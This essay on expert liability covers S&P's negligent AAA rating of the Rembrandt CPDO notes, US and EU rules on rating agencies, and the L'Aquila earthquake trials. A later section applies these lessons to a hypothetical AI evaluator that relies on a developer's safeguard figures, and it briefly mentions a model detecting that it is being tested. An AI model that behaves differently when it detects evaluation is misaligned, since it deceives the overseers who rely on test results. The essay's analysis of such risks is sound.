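An investor who shows that a credit rating agency owed them a duty of care must still prove that the agency was careless. This is difficult when the agency said only that default was unlikely, because a default can happen even when the agency assessed the risk carefully.

In 2012 an Australian judge found Standard & Poor's (S&P) negligent for giving its top rating, AAA, to an investment that collapsed in the financial crisis. Three appeal judges agreed in 2014. They judged the rating, a statement about probability, by how S&P had arrived at it, and the collapse played almost no part in their reasoning.

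### How the Rembrandt notes worked

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in 2006 and sold Australian versions as "Rembrandt notes". Someone who bought the notes was in effect selling insurance against defaults by large companies. The trial judge, Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd*, agreed with evidence that the product was "grotesquely complicated". Its main steps were:

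1. Investors bought notes. Their money backed insurance against default by 250 companies in North America and Europe.
2. The fund could insure up to 15 times the amount invested, so A$1 million of notes could back A$15 million of insurance.
3. The fund earned a premium, which traders call the spread. At a premium of 0.32% a year, insuring 15 times the investment brought in 4.8% of the investment each year.
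4. Every six months the fund closed its contracts and sold new ones. If the market premium had risen since the last sale, closing the old contracts cost money. If it had fallen, the fund made a profit.
5. After a loss, the fund sold more insurance to win the money back, up to the limit of 15 times. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles the bet after losing.
6. If the fund grew large enough to cover everything it had promised to pay, it stopped taking risks. If it shrank below 10% of the original investment, it closed and investors lost about 90% of their money.

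Investors could therefore lose nearly everything even if none of the 250 companies defaulted. A one-percentage-point rise in the premium costs the seller of a five-year contract roughly 4.5% of the insured amount. When the contracts insure 15 times the investment, that loss is about two thirds of the investors' money. The fund would then earn more on new contracts, but it needed premiums to fall back towards their usual level before its money ran out.

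### Where the AAA rating came from

S&P used AAA for borrowers with an "extremely strong" capacity to pay their debts. To get that rating, the CPDO's notes had to have less than a 0.728% chance of failing to pay in full over ten years. S&P estimated that chance by simulating random paths for the premium, typically 100,000 of them, and the notes qualified if fewer than 728 paths ended in default.

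The paths were random, but their range depended on a few inputs the analysts chose. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would test the product. It found a set of inputs that would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to use them.

| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | What S&P used | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium at the start | 0.36% | 0.36% | Right for the first CPDO, too high for both Rembrandt series |
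| Long-run average premium | 1% | 0.4% for one year, then 0.8% for nine | A historical average of slightly over 0.5% |
| Volatility (how widely the premium swings) | 25% | 15% | About 28% |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% | 40% | Reasonable, but not cautious |
| Gain from holding contracts as they age | 7% | 7% | Defensible, but the notes would have rated below investment grade without it |

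The assumption that mattered most was volatility. S&P began with 35%, the figure it had used for another product tied to the same companies, but the notes could not reach AAA at that level. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing five times that the historical average was 15%, and S&P believed it. Jagot found that S&P could easily have calculated the average itself and that any competent agency would have done so. The true figure was about 28%, and she concluded that S&P could not rationally have given the notes a AAA rating using it.

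S&P rejected ABN Amro's long-run average premium of 1%, because it was about double what the market had ever averaged. It assumed instead that premiums would stay at 0.4% for one year and then rise to 0.8%. Higher premiums made the notes look safer in the model because they brought in more income. If S&P had assumed that premiums would stay at 0.4% for two years, the notes would not have qualified for AAA. Jagot could find no reason for choosing one year over two except that one year produced the desired rating.

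The model also left out the cost to the fund when a company's credit weakened without a default. It treated premiums and defaults as unrelated, although premiums usually rise because investors expect more defaults. As a result, the notes could look safer in the model when the market became more dangerous.

### Two more ratings, and a model nobody ran

S&P gave the first Rembrandt series a AAA rating on 5 September 2006, relying on simulations from a month earlier. By the day of the rating, the premium had fallen from 0.36% to about 0.32%. At that level, the notes would have failed S&P's test even if S&P had kept every other favourable assumption.

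By October S&P's staff had realised that the notes could not earn AAA at a premium of 0.32%, and had decided to raise the volatility assumption to 25%. ABN Amro described the second series as a copy of the first, and on 31 October S&P rated it AAA without running the model. The second series would have failed the test at 25% volatility.

S&P's own analysts had doubts. One analyst who had worked on the rating called S&P's ratings of these products "analytical bs at its worst". A colleague in New York wrote that ABN Amro had "simply bulldozed" the rating through.

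Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that took deposits from councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of the second series and sold about A$16 million of it to 13 councils. When the financial crisis began in 2007, premiums rose and stayed high, the conditions most likely to make the notes fail. S&P cut the notes' rating to BBB+ in February 2008. LGFS's investment policy then required it to sell its remaining notes, at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until the fund closed in October 2008 and got back less than 10% of their money.

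Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. Greenacre and O'Connor's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* puts those losses at about A$16 million before interest. S&P and ABN Amro also had to split LGFS's own loss. S&P's total share, including part of an earlier settlement with another investor, was roughly A$14 million.

### Why the rating was careless and not just wrong

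The expert witnesses disagreed about many details, but they agreed that a competent agency had to at least test the notes under both the conditions it expected and exceptional but plausible ones. Agencies could reasonably differ about how bad the exceptional conditions should be. S&P had not met this minimum. Two of its main inputs were unreasonably optimistic, two were defensible but untested against worse conditions, and only its assumption about defaults was suitably cautious.

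Whether S&P was careless doesn't depend on the crisis. An expert could have put 28% into S&P's model in 2006 and obtained the same result as the experts at the trial. Jagot wrote that S&P "either did or did not exercise reasonable care" on the day it gave the rating, in a passage reprinted in *On rating Rembrandts* (2012), a blog post about the financial modelling in the case. The notes' performance determined only whether the investors had a loss to sue over.

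If S&P had used the right volatility, calculated a 3% chance of default and given the notes a lower grade, the notes would still have collapsed in 2008, but nobody could have called S&P careless because of it. If the crisis had never come and the notes had paid in full, S&P's actual work would have been just as poor, but no investor would have had a reason to sue.

The outcome was weak evidence anyway. All CPDOs of this type were bets on the same 250 companies, so they were likely to fail together.

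Some investors had lost earlier lawsuits because the court could not check the rating. In this case it could, because S&P had attached a number to the AAA grade and used a model that other people could rerun.

#### The appeal

On appeal, S&P accepted that its rating was flawed but denied that it owed investors a duty of care. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) reports S&P's argument that such a duty would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". The judges replied that S&P only had to take reasonable care and have reasonable grounds for its opinion. Unlike a guarantor, S&P could have avoided liability for a failed investment by doing competent work.

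S&P also raised Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability. The judges answered that S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that the notes would have at most 80 investors. Such a group resembles the limited group in section 552, although the judges applied Australian law.

S&P's disclaimers did not protect it. As Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains, S&P had written that its ratings were not investment advice. The judges agreed, but said a rating is an expert opinion, which the disclaimer did not cover. Russell (2014), in *Expert legal commentary*, adds that a disclaimer must be unambiguous and prominent.

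Courts elsewhere may not follow the ruling, which relied heavily on the finding that the investors could not "second-guess" the rating. Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would accept this so readily, because English judges expect sophisticated investors to form their own view of the risk of default. According to CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, similar claims will probably be harder to win when the product is simpler.

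### The problem of hindsight

Jagot wrote her 1,459-page judgment six years after the ratings, with help from experts who all knew which risk had destroyed the notes. The analysts at S&P had far less time and did not know what would happen to the notes. Critics can reasonably worry that any rating would look foolish after so much scrutiny, and Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment suggests that a warning about hindsight would not have helped much.

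The worry is partly justified for the assumption that low premiums would last only one year. Any investment that barely qualifies for AAA will fail to qualify if an analyst makes one input slightly worse, and a lawyer can always point to that input afterwards. But S&P's main problem was that it had no independent reason for choosing one year.

The hindsight objection is much weaker for volatility, because the average was based on past prices and was the same in 2006 as in 2012. S&P's analysts also wrote down their doubts while the notes were still performing, so those doubts did not come from hindsight.

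A similar case arose at Moody's, S&P's main competitor, which discovered in 2007 that a coding error had made its own CPDO ratings too high. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in 2010 that a Moody's committee had left the ratings unchanged, partly to protect the firm's reputation. A court needs no special insight to see that this was wrong, because the case did not depend on professional judgement.

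But few claimants will have evidence as good as the councils had. Without a numerical threshold, a model to run again or candid emails, a judge has to rely on expert witnesses who already know that the investment failed. One safeguard would be to give the experts files from both failed investments and investments that paid in full, without saying which were which. If they criticised both kinds equally often, the supposed faults would probably be normal practice. This would not prove that the practice was good enough, but it would stop the claimant from presenting an ordinary shortcut as an obvious blunder.

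### When a rating is protected speech

American rating agencies have long argued that their ratings are opinions, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects opinions from lawsuits. The argument has worked best for ratings released to the general public.

In 1993 a Colorado school district hired two rating agencies, but not Moody's, to rate its new bonds. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article that described the outlook for the district's debt as "negative". Buyers cancelled their orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate. It sued Moody's for $769,000, saying that the agency had acted out of spite and used old information.

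The appeal court ruled for Moody's. Henry (1999) explained in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* that the Constitution protects an opinion on a matter of public concern unless it states or implies something that a court could prove false. "Negative outlook" was too vague to prove false. Two analysts could look at the same finances and disagree because one worried more about new tax limits and the other cared more about rising property values. The phrase was therefore protected even if Moody's had used it out of spite, as alleged.

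Judge Henry warned, however, that an agency could not protect itself simply by using the word "opinion". Moody's sells its opinions much as a lawyer sells an opinion on who owns a piece of land. If Moody's had supported its negative outlook with a specific false statement of fact, the district might have won.

Other courts protected agencies by requiring plaintiffs to prove "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An agency that was merely careless would win under this rule. Law Journal Newsletters' *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (2010) gives the example of *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), which involved the rating of a publicly held company.

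#### Ratings sold in private

The defence was weaker when agencies rated complicated products for a few buyers. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank et al v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), investors had lost money on Cheyne, a fund that borrowed cheaply for short periods to buy longer-term debts, many of them linked to risky American mortgages. The agencies had given Cheyne's notes their highest ratings. Judge Shira Scheindlin held that the ratings were not a matter of public concern because they had gone to a select group of investors in a private sale. She allowed the fraud claims against the agencies to continue but dismissed the others.

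According to ABC News' *Ruling*, she wrote that investors could challenge a rating if the agency did not genuinely and reasonably believe it, or if the rating had no basis in fact. In another New York case, the agencies' *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012) argued for a narrower test, in which a court must ask whether an agency actually disbelieved its opinion when it gave it. S&P might have passed that test for its first CPDO rating, because its analysts sincerely believed the 15% figure even though they had failed to check it.

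The two sides in the Abu Dhabi case settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial was due to start, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm for the investors.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had invested $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two similar funds. All three had top ratings and collapsed. The California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees’ Retirement System v. Moody’s Investors Service, Inc* (2014) sets out CalPERS's claims. CalPERS said that the agencies had helped design the funds they rated and had ignored the foreseeable danger that, in a bad market, a fund might be unable to borrow more or sell what it owned. It also said that part of an agency's fee often depended on the notes reaching the market. An agency could earn $300,000 to $1 million for rating one of these funds, compared with about $50,000 for an ordinary city bond of the same size.

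The agencies answered that CalPERS was looking for someone to blame after leaving its investment decisions to outside managers. ABI's *Moodys S&P Say CalPERS Looking for Ratings Scapegoat* puts CalPERS's losses at almost $800 million. Berman Tabacco's *Case Update*, written by CalPERS's lawyers, says the judges refused First Amendment protection because the agencies had rated obscure private securities that they had helped to create. The court decided only that CalPERS's case was strong enough to continue, and CalPERS never had to prove carelessness at trial. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

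#### The government's settlement with S&P

The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 for about $5 billion. Because the claim was fraud, the department had to show dishonesty, not just poor work. Many states sued too. California's attorney general accused S&P of using "guesses" and "magic numbers" to inflate its ratings, according to National Mortgage News' *S&P Loses Second Bid to Toss California Mortgage Ratings Lawsuit*.

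S&P had promised publicly that its ratings were independent and objective, and its business depended on investors believing this. But it told the court that these promises were "puffery", vague boasting that no sensible buyer takes literally. The judge rejected this argument in July 2013.

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts saying that concern for its business relationships had influenced when it updated one of its rating models. Moody's reached a similar settlement for $864 million in 2017.

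These sums are far larger than the roughly A$14 million that S&P owed in Australia, but they are poor evidence of carelessness, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The agreed facts are more informative because they describe an agency that let its commercial interests affect its method, which is a fault whether or not the rated securities later default.

### Dodd-Frank and the raters' refusal

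Congress tried to end the agencies' special treatment in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, where it declared that they should face the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts. Under the Act, investors can now get a securities fraud claim against an agency past its first stage by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed either to investigate the information its method relied on or to have it verified by a competent source independent of the issuer.

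S&P's use of ABN Amro's volatility figure fits this description well. But an investor would still need to show that S&P was reckless, and an honest failure to check might not be enough.

The Act also repealed Rule 436(g), an SEC rule from the early 1980s that had exempted the main rating agencies from section 11, the law on experts named in a prospectus. After the repeal, a company that wanted to put a rating in its prospectus needed the agency's written consent, and an agency that consented would accept section 11 liability.

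The agencies refused to consent. This caused an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as car loans. SEC rules required the prospectus for many of these bonds to state their ratings, so companies could not lawfully sell them to the public without the agencies' consent. Companies began to postpone sales. On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. In November, the staff extended this temporary relief indefinitely.

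The agencies' refusal is only limited evidence that assessors will abandon a market if the law makes them liable, because the agencies gave up very little by refusing. Issuers still paid them for ratings, and investors could still read the ratings outside the prospectus. We don't know what the agencies would have done if refusing had cost them their fees.

The episode is better evidence about regulators, who had made the agencies' work compulsory, so that the agencies could halt a whole market by refusing. A government could put itself in the same position by requiring AI developers to publish a named evaluator's opinion before releasing a model.

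### Europe's higher bar

The European Union gave investors a right to sue rating agencies in 2013. An investor must prove that the agency broke the EU's rules for raters intentionally or with gross negligence, and that the breach affected the rating. The investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably. Clarke and Edwards note that this condition is meant to discourage people from trusting ratings too much. Investors can also bring other claims where national law allows them.

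The Rembrandt ratings show where the line between ordinary and gross negligence might fall. S&P's original failure to calculate volatility could be ordinary negligence, because it believed what a large bank had told it. But when S&P rated the second series, it knew that the volatility figure was wrong and the premium was too low, and it did not run the model. A court could easily call that gross negligence.

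The EU rule therefore gives an agency some protection when it makes an honest mistake, and makes a judge influenced by hindsight less likely to punish a reasonable choice. But investors bear the losses from ordinary carelessness, which is probably much more common.

### When the example evaluator would be careless

Suppose the example evaluator defined "no material help" as useful answers to fewer than 1% of requests. In its tests, the model without safeguards gave useful answers 20% of the time. The developer said its safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests. The evaluator multiplied 20% by the 1% that got through, obtained 0.2%, and reported that the model had passed.

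If the safeguards blocked only 90% of requests, and were equally good at stopping useful and useless answers, the correct figure was 2% and the model should have failed. The evaluator could have checked this by sending 200 harmful requests. About two should have got through if the developer was right, and about 20 if the safeguards blocked only 90%.

As in the volatility mistake, the conclusion depended on a number that came from the company with the most to gain, and the evaluator could have checked it. Under Hand's formula, skipping a check that cost $5,000 would be careless if the check reduced the chance of a $300 million loss by even one in 50,000.

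Other mistakes are harder to classify:

| What the evaluator did | Closest fact in the Rembrandt case | Was it careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the developer's figure for its safeguards although it could have tested them | S&P accepted 15% volatility | Probably |
| Applied old results to a changed model without new tests | S&P rated the second series without running the model | Probably |
| Found that the model passed with 10 attempts per task but failed with 20, and reported only the first result | S&P assumed one year of low premiums, not two | Probably, and it might be fraud |
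| Left out a check that some other evaluators make | S&P ignored companies whose credit weakened | It depends on how common and useful the check is |
| Used one respected method when another would have found the danger | None; Jagot said the case was not about choosing between methods | No |
| Missed a type of attack that nobody had yet discovered | None | No |

An evaluator with only four weeks of access would not be careless for omitting a test that takes four months, but it would have to tell readers that it had omitted the test.

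#### Judging work in a young field

The experts in the Rembrandt case could describe a minimum standard that every competent rating agency would meet, but experts on AI evaluation would agree on less. For example, they might all say that an evaluator should consider whether the model had detected that it was being tested, but disagree about what to do if it had.

A court could still compare the evaluator's work with the evaluator's own standards. S&P had set the 0.728% limit itself, and it had used 35% volatility for a similar product. If the example evaluator normally tests a developer's safeguards but skipped that step this time, it would need a good explanation.

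Moody's avoided liability in Colorado partly because "negative outlook" had no exact meaning. This gives evaluators a reason to be vague. A claimant's lawyer can check a 1% threshold and published test results, but can do little with "we have no major concerns," which is also much less useful to everyone else. A lawmaker who wanted precise reports could offer some legal protection to evaluators that publish their thresholds, inputs and known gaps.

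American evaluators may also have a better free speech defence than the raters did in the private sales, because they often publish their reports and the danger that AI poses to hospitals is a matter of public concern. But "no material help in attacking hospital networks" is a more specific claim than "negative outlook", and a court could test it, particularly if the report defines "material". Any statement about which tests the evaluator ran would be a statement of fact, and the First Amendment gives much less protection to a false one.

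Sometimes the careful choice is to give no rating. *On rating Rembrandts* argues that no agency should have rated the notes, even at a lower grade. A AAA company that defaults usually repays part of its debt, but a CPDO that failed would lose 90% of its investors' money, so the same rating described two different risks. Similarly, an evaluator that cannot measure a danger reliably in four weeks can report its test results and decline to say whether the model is safe.

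## Can a reassuring statement cause a death: the L'Aquila trials

After an earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, courts had to decide whether victims had stayed indoors because of a reassuring statement, and whether they would have lived if nobody had made it. Unlike an investor who lost money on a bad credit rating, the victims could not tell a court what they had relied on and why.

### The tremors, the meeting and the interview

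Small earthquakes shook the area for months before the large one. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local amateur, added to the alarm by predicting a strong earthquake from his measurements of radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. Geologists dismissed his method as unsound, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

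On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1 hit the city. The same day, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more tremors, which no seismologist could have supported. The national Civil Protection Department then called a group of experts to meet in L'Aquila the next day. The stated aim was to give citizens all the information scientists had.

Seven of the men at that meeting later stood trial. Franco Barberi, Enzo Boschi, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi studied earthquakes or volcanoes. Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce were earthquake engineers, and Bernardo De Bernardinis was the department's deputy head.

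Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012) reprints the charge, which includes several of the statements that prosecutors objected to. One was that strong earthquakes in the region come at very long intervals, so a shock like the one in 1703 was "improbable" in the short term, though nobody could rule it out completely. Another was that there was no reason to treat a run of small tremors as the forerunner of a big one.

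De Bernardinis went much further in a television interview, calling the tremors normal for the area and saying there was no danger. He added that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable because the ground was continually discharging energy. He recorded the interview before the meeting, but the station broadcast it afterwards, so viewers could easily take his words for the experts' conclusion. Crispi notes that De Bernardinis did not correct his statements at the press conference after the meeting.

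*Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports that many scientists reject the idea that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. One reason is that each unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,000 times as much as one of magnitude 4.1. Even a few hundred small tremors would hardly reduce the energy available for a large earthquake.

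Two more tremors woke people on the last night, at 22:48 on 5 April and at 00:39 on 6 April. Neither was stronger than the tremor of 30 March. At 03:32 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 destroyed much of the city, killing 309 people and injuring about 1,600.

### What the prosecutors alleged

Prosecutors accused all seven men of negligent manslaughter and negligently causing injury. The charge was not failure to predict the earthquake, although many people remember the case that way. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk, and had then given the authorities and the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. As a result, they argued, 37 named people had stayed indoors and died, and five more had been hurt.

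Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. He agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013). He wrote in his reasons, "'Science' is not being put on trial" (quoted in Research Professional News, *Science not on trial, says L'Aquila judge*, 2013).

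Billi thought the experts had ignored relevant studies and analysed too little. Seismic risk depends on how likely strong shaking is, how easily the buildings collapse, and how many people are inside them. Billi's judgment has separate chapters on all three and on L'Aquila's earthquake history. Experts can tell that many of a city's buildings would not survive an earthquake even if they can't predict when one will come.

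He also held that the defendants had joined in a "media operation" to calm the public. He called their participation "conscious and uncritical" (Physics World, *L'Aquila verdict quashed*) and thought this made their guilt worse.

The popular account is therefore wrong about prediction but partly right. Half of the charge concerned the quality of a scientific discussion, and Billi was prepared to send people to prison because he considered it too superficial. He also treated seven men with different roles as one group. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* objects that Selvaggi was there only to accompany his boss, and asks whether it was the meeting, the press conference or the interview that killed people.

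### Proving what the victims would have done

Families in L'Aquila had a rule, passed from father to son, to leave the house after a strong tremor because a worse one might follow. The prosecutors argued that the victims had followed this rule until 31 March and then dropped it. The victims stayed in bed when the two tremors came on the last night.

Nobody could ask the victims why, so the court relied on relatives and friends. As Crispi describes it, the judges went through the victims one by one and asked three questions:

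- Did the victim find the official message reassuring?
- Was the message decisive in the victim's choice to stay indoors?
- If the victim had gone out, would they have stayed out until 3:32?

The earthquake came almost three hours after the second tremor, so someone who usually stood in the street for 20 minutes after a tremor and then went back to bed would have died even without the reassuring statement.

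According to the headings of his judgment, Billi found the causal link for 29 of the 37 dead and four of the five injured. Nine of the 37 died in the same building in via Campo di Fossa, and he found the link for only six of them. All nine had lived in the same city and died in the same collapse, so the difference lay in what each had heard, thought and usually done.

A judge can find each of the three steps likely and still doubt the whole chain. If the steps are independent and the judge is 90% sure of each, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. That would be enough for most civil claims, which need only be more likely true than false, but it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

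The testimony also had weaknesses. Many of the relatives were claiming compensation in the same trial, and they were recalling ordinary family conversations more than two years later, after much publicity. People may also have stopped going outdoors for other reasons. After months of tremors that did little damage, some were probably tired of standing in the cold. A better test would have compared people who saw the interview with similar neighbours who missed it. If both groups stayed indoors equally often, the interview probably made little difference.

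But it is easier to prove what a person usually did than what she was thinking. If a woman ran outside after every strong tremor until 30 March, then saw the interview, repeated the phrase about energy to her sister and stayed indoors a few days later, that is quite good evidence that the interview influenced her decision to stay.

### Whether a free choice can have a cause

The defence argued that even reassured people had remained free to leave, and that their own decision to stay broke the causal link between the defendants' words and the deaths. Billi answered that the victims had only seemed free, because the information they received was incomplete and untrue.

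In a passage of *Nesso causale ed addebito di colpa nella sentenza "Grandi Rischi"* that Crispi quotes, Galluccio (2014) criticises this answer for mixing up two questions. Whether the information was true matters for deciding if the defendants were careless. For causation, it is enough that the victims believed it and treated it as a good reason to stay. Galluccio's argument is more convincing than Billi's version. A driver who sets off because a mechanic told her that her brakes were sound makes a free choice, but the mechanic's words are still one of the causes if the brakes fail and she crashes.

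Italian lawyers use the term "psychic causation" for cases where a statement affects another person's mind and that person then does something with physical consequences. The effect on the mind is hard to prove because no scientific law describes it in the way that pharmacology describes the effect of a poison.

Italian criminal courts normally explain causation with a scientific law, which may be statistical, or with a reliable generalisation from everyday experience. The prosecution offered what it said was a scientific law, presented by a cultural anthropologist. He argued that people in uncertain situations use messages from trusted institutions to form a shared picture of what is happening, and then act on it. Billi accepted the theory, but added that common sense would have led him to the same result.

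The appeal court rejected the theory because it had no known error rate and the judges did not think anyone had validated it scientifically. Crispi explains that the method was also somewhat circular. The anthropologist developed the theory for this case from the accounts of the victims' relatives and friends, and the prosecution then used it to interpret the same accounts.

The appeal judges relied instead on the everyday experience that people normally give weight to what public authorities tell them about a danger, especially when the authorities claim scientific support. Italian law lists informing the public among the ways of preventing disasters, which would make little sense if nobody changed their behaviour in response. The judges treated this generalisation only as a hypothesis, checked it against the facts about each victim, and considered other explanations.

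Critics doubted that this was enough for a criminal conviction. Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, points out that any argument from probability leaves some doubt, and suggests that the accused should have the benefit of it. That standard would rule out every criminal conviction, because all of them rest on evidence that leaves some doubt. Crispi cites a stronger objection from other legal scholars, who fear that if the harm consists in spoiling someone's free decision, judges will end up punishing bad advice as if it were killing.

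### Why the scientists went free and De Bernardinis did not

On 10 November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* reports that his sentence was suspended. The judges acquitted him over 16 of the 29 deaths, leaving his conviction for the other 13.

The judges acquitted the experts because they separated the experts' discussion from the public statements. They treated the meeting as a private one between experts, whose scientific conclusions were substantially correct. The experts' lawyers had argued that their clients could not be held accountable for what De Bernardinis told a journalist, particularly as the minutes had not been published before the earthquake.

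The appeal court then had to decide whether De Bernardinis's own words had caused any of the deaths. According to Crispi, it upheld his conviction for victims where it found that the person had a firm habit of going outdoors, encountered his words directly, found them reassuring, and changed the habit because of them. For the remaining 16 victims, the judges did not find the causal link proved beyond reasonable doubt.

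The appeal court's test was harder to meet than the one in the first trial. If a victim had heard from a colleague that "the experts" had met and were not worried, Billi could connect the death to the group as a whole, but the appeal court needed a connection to one official's statement. That test would also exclude someone who had always slept through tremors, or who had heard the interview but remained frightened and stayed inside for some other reason.

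De Bernardinis made one broadcast to everyone, so the split of 13 and 16 does not mean that he was more careful towards some people than others. The number of deaths he was guilty of depended on what families could remember and prove.

In November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, upheld the six acquittals and the one conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. The court published its reasons on 24 March 2016. Cavallo, a strong critic of the first verdict, quotes the two most important passages.

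The first protects research and discussion. The judges wrote that Billi had tried to severely restrict the process of gaining knowledge, perhaps because he confused it with informing people. In their view, scientists must be completely free to explore ideas, and their social responsibility begins only when they make their work public.

The second passage sets a demanding standard for officials. Because a civil protection body is doing practical work to prevent harm when it tells the public about a danger, what it says must be transparent, scientifically correct, clear and impossible to misread. De Bernardinis failed this standard badly. Before the meeting called to assess the danger, he announced that scientists saw none.

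The division is sensible, but it discourages experts from correcting officials who misstate their advice. An expert who gives a correct and cautious opinion in private, then sees an official turn it into "no danger" on television, is safe from liability as long as the expert keeps quiet. Correcting the official publicly would save lives, but it would also expose the expert to liability for that public statement. A court could reduce this problem by being lenient toward experts who honestly try to correct the record.

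Some also dispute whether criminal law belongs here at all. Under Italian law, ordinary carelessness is enough for manslaughter. Domenico Notaro, in the round table by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, argues that such disasters usually come from poor organisation by many people, so prosecutors struggle to hold one individual responsible. He also warns that if officials must respond to dangers that scientists can barely describe, they can't know in advance what the law requires of them. D'Alessandro, Catino and colleagues (2026) include a proposal to limit the criminal liability of Italian civil protection officials to gross negligence. Even under that limit, De Bernardinis might have been convicted, since he offered the public a scientific reassurance without waiting for the scientists.

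### What the experts could have told people

The absolute risk of an event is the chance that it will happen, and relative risk compares that chance with the usual one. Absolute risk can be many times higher than usual and still be low.

L'Aquila's own history gives a rough illustration. The charge mentions the strong earthquake of 1703, and the next disaster on that scale came 306 years later. If such an earthquake happens about once in 300 years, the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 15,600. Suppose the tremors made it 100 times as likely. The chance for that week would rise to about 1 in 156, or 0.6%. (One interval between earthquakes is a poor basis for a real forecast, and the factor of 100 is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

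On these figures, it would be true to say both that the danger is a hundred times greater than usual and that there is a 99.4% chance that nothing will happen this week. A fair statement would need to include both, because the first alone could start a panic and the second alone could reassure people enough to go back to bed.

The right advice also depends on what people are deciding. A mayor who emptied the city whenever the weekly risk reached 1 in 156 would evacuate it needlessly about 155 times for every earthquake, and evacuation is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Spending a night outdoors is much less of a burden. If the weekly risk is spread evenly, it is about 1 in 1,100 a night. Someone in a weak building who had a one in four chance of dying in a large earthquake would face about a 1 in 4,400 chance of death by sleeping at home, and many people would rather sleep in the car than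 take that risk.

The experts could therefore have advised against evacuation without undermining the local habit of going outside after a strong tremor. They could have said that a destructive earthquake remained unlikely but was more likely than usual, and that they couldn't tell when one would come. They could have added that many old buildings in the area would not withstand one, and that they knew of no reason for residents to give up the habit.

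Making such a statement requires no ability to predict earthquakes. It would not have satisfied people who wanted to hear that they were safe, and some of them might have stayed indoors anyway. But a prosecutor would have found it very difficult to argue that the statement had persuaded anyone to give up a precaution.

The actual discussion included some of the right information. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown a hazard map on 31 March with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Such a map describes danger over decades, which gives residents a reason to strengthen their houses, but it doesn't show whether the danger is greater this week than last week. Saying that small tremors aren't a reliable sign of a coming large earthquake is also different from saying that they leave the risk unchanged. Most swarms can end harmlessly even if a large earthquake is much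 more likely during a swarm than at other times.

### Silence or better communication

The first verdict dismayed seismologists around the world. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, said in an article reprinted by Scientific American that the threat of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". Scientists advise governments partly out of public duty, and few would do so if one misjudged meeting could lead to six years in prison. After the appeal, Stefano Gresta, the head of Italy's geophysics institute, said the ruling had restored the credibility of the country's scientists.

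Others thought the scientists had misunderstood the case. Science in the net's *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons* describes an American scholar's view that the trial was about whether seven men had communicated a risk properly and had nothing to do with seismology. On this view, a correct analysis was no defence if the public misunderstood the risk.

*Historical decision or dangerous precedent*, by Putinei and Queloz, applies both descriptions to the first verdict. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal had reached an appropriate result, because the experts' analysis was technically correct and she saw nothing criminally negligent in it. But she did not think seismologists should feel vindicated, saying that "a technically correct prediction that is not used correctly is not a good prediction."

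Jones's position fits the evidence best. The experts had no good reason to expect prison for a cautious opinion, and after Billi's verdict it was reasonable to fear that experts would stop speaking. That fear was less reasonable after the Court of Cassation's ruling, which experts can satisfy by describing the evidence accurately and choosing their words carefully. There is still a danger that officials will protect themselves by warning about everything.

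Some of the families were dissatisfied. People outside the appeal court shouted "shame" when the judges acquitted six of the defendants. Many had wanted a public finding that the state had failed them, and one official's conviction, with a suspended sentence, seemed a small acknowledgement of that.

### Claims for compensation

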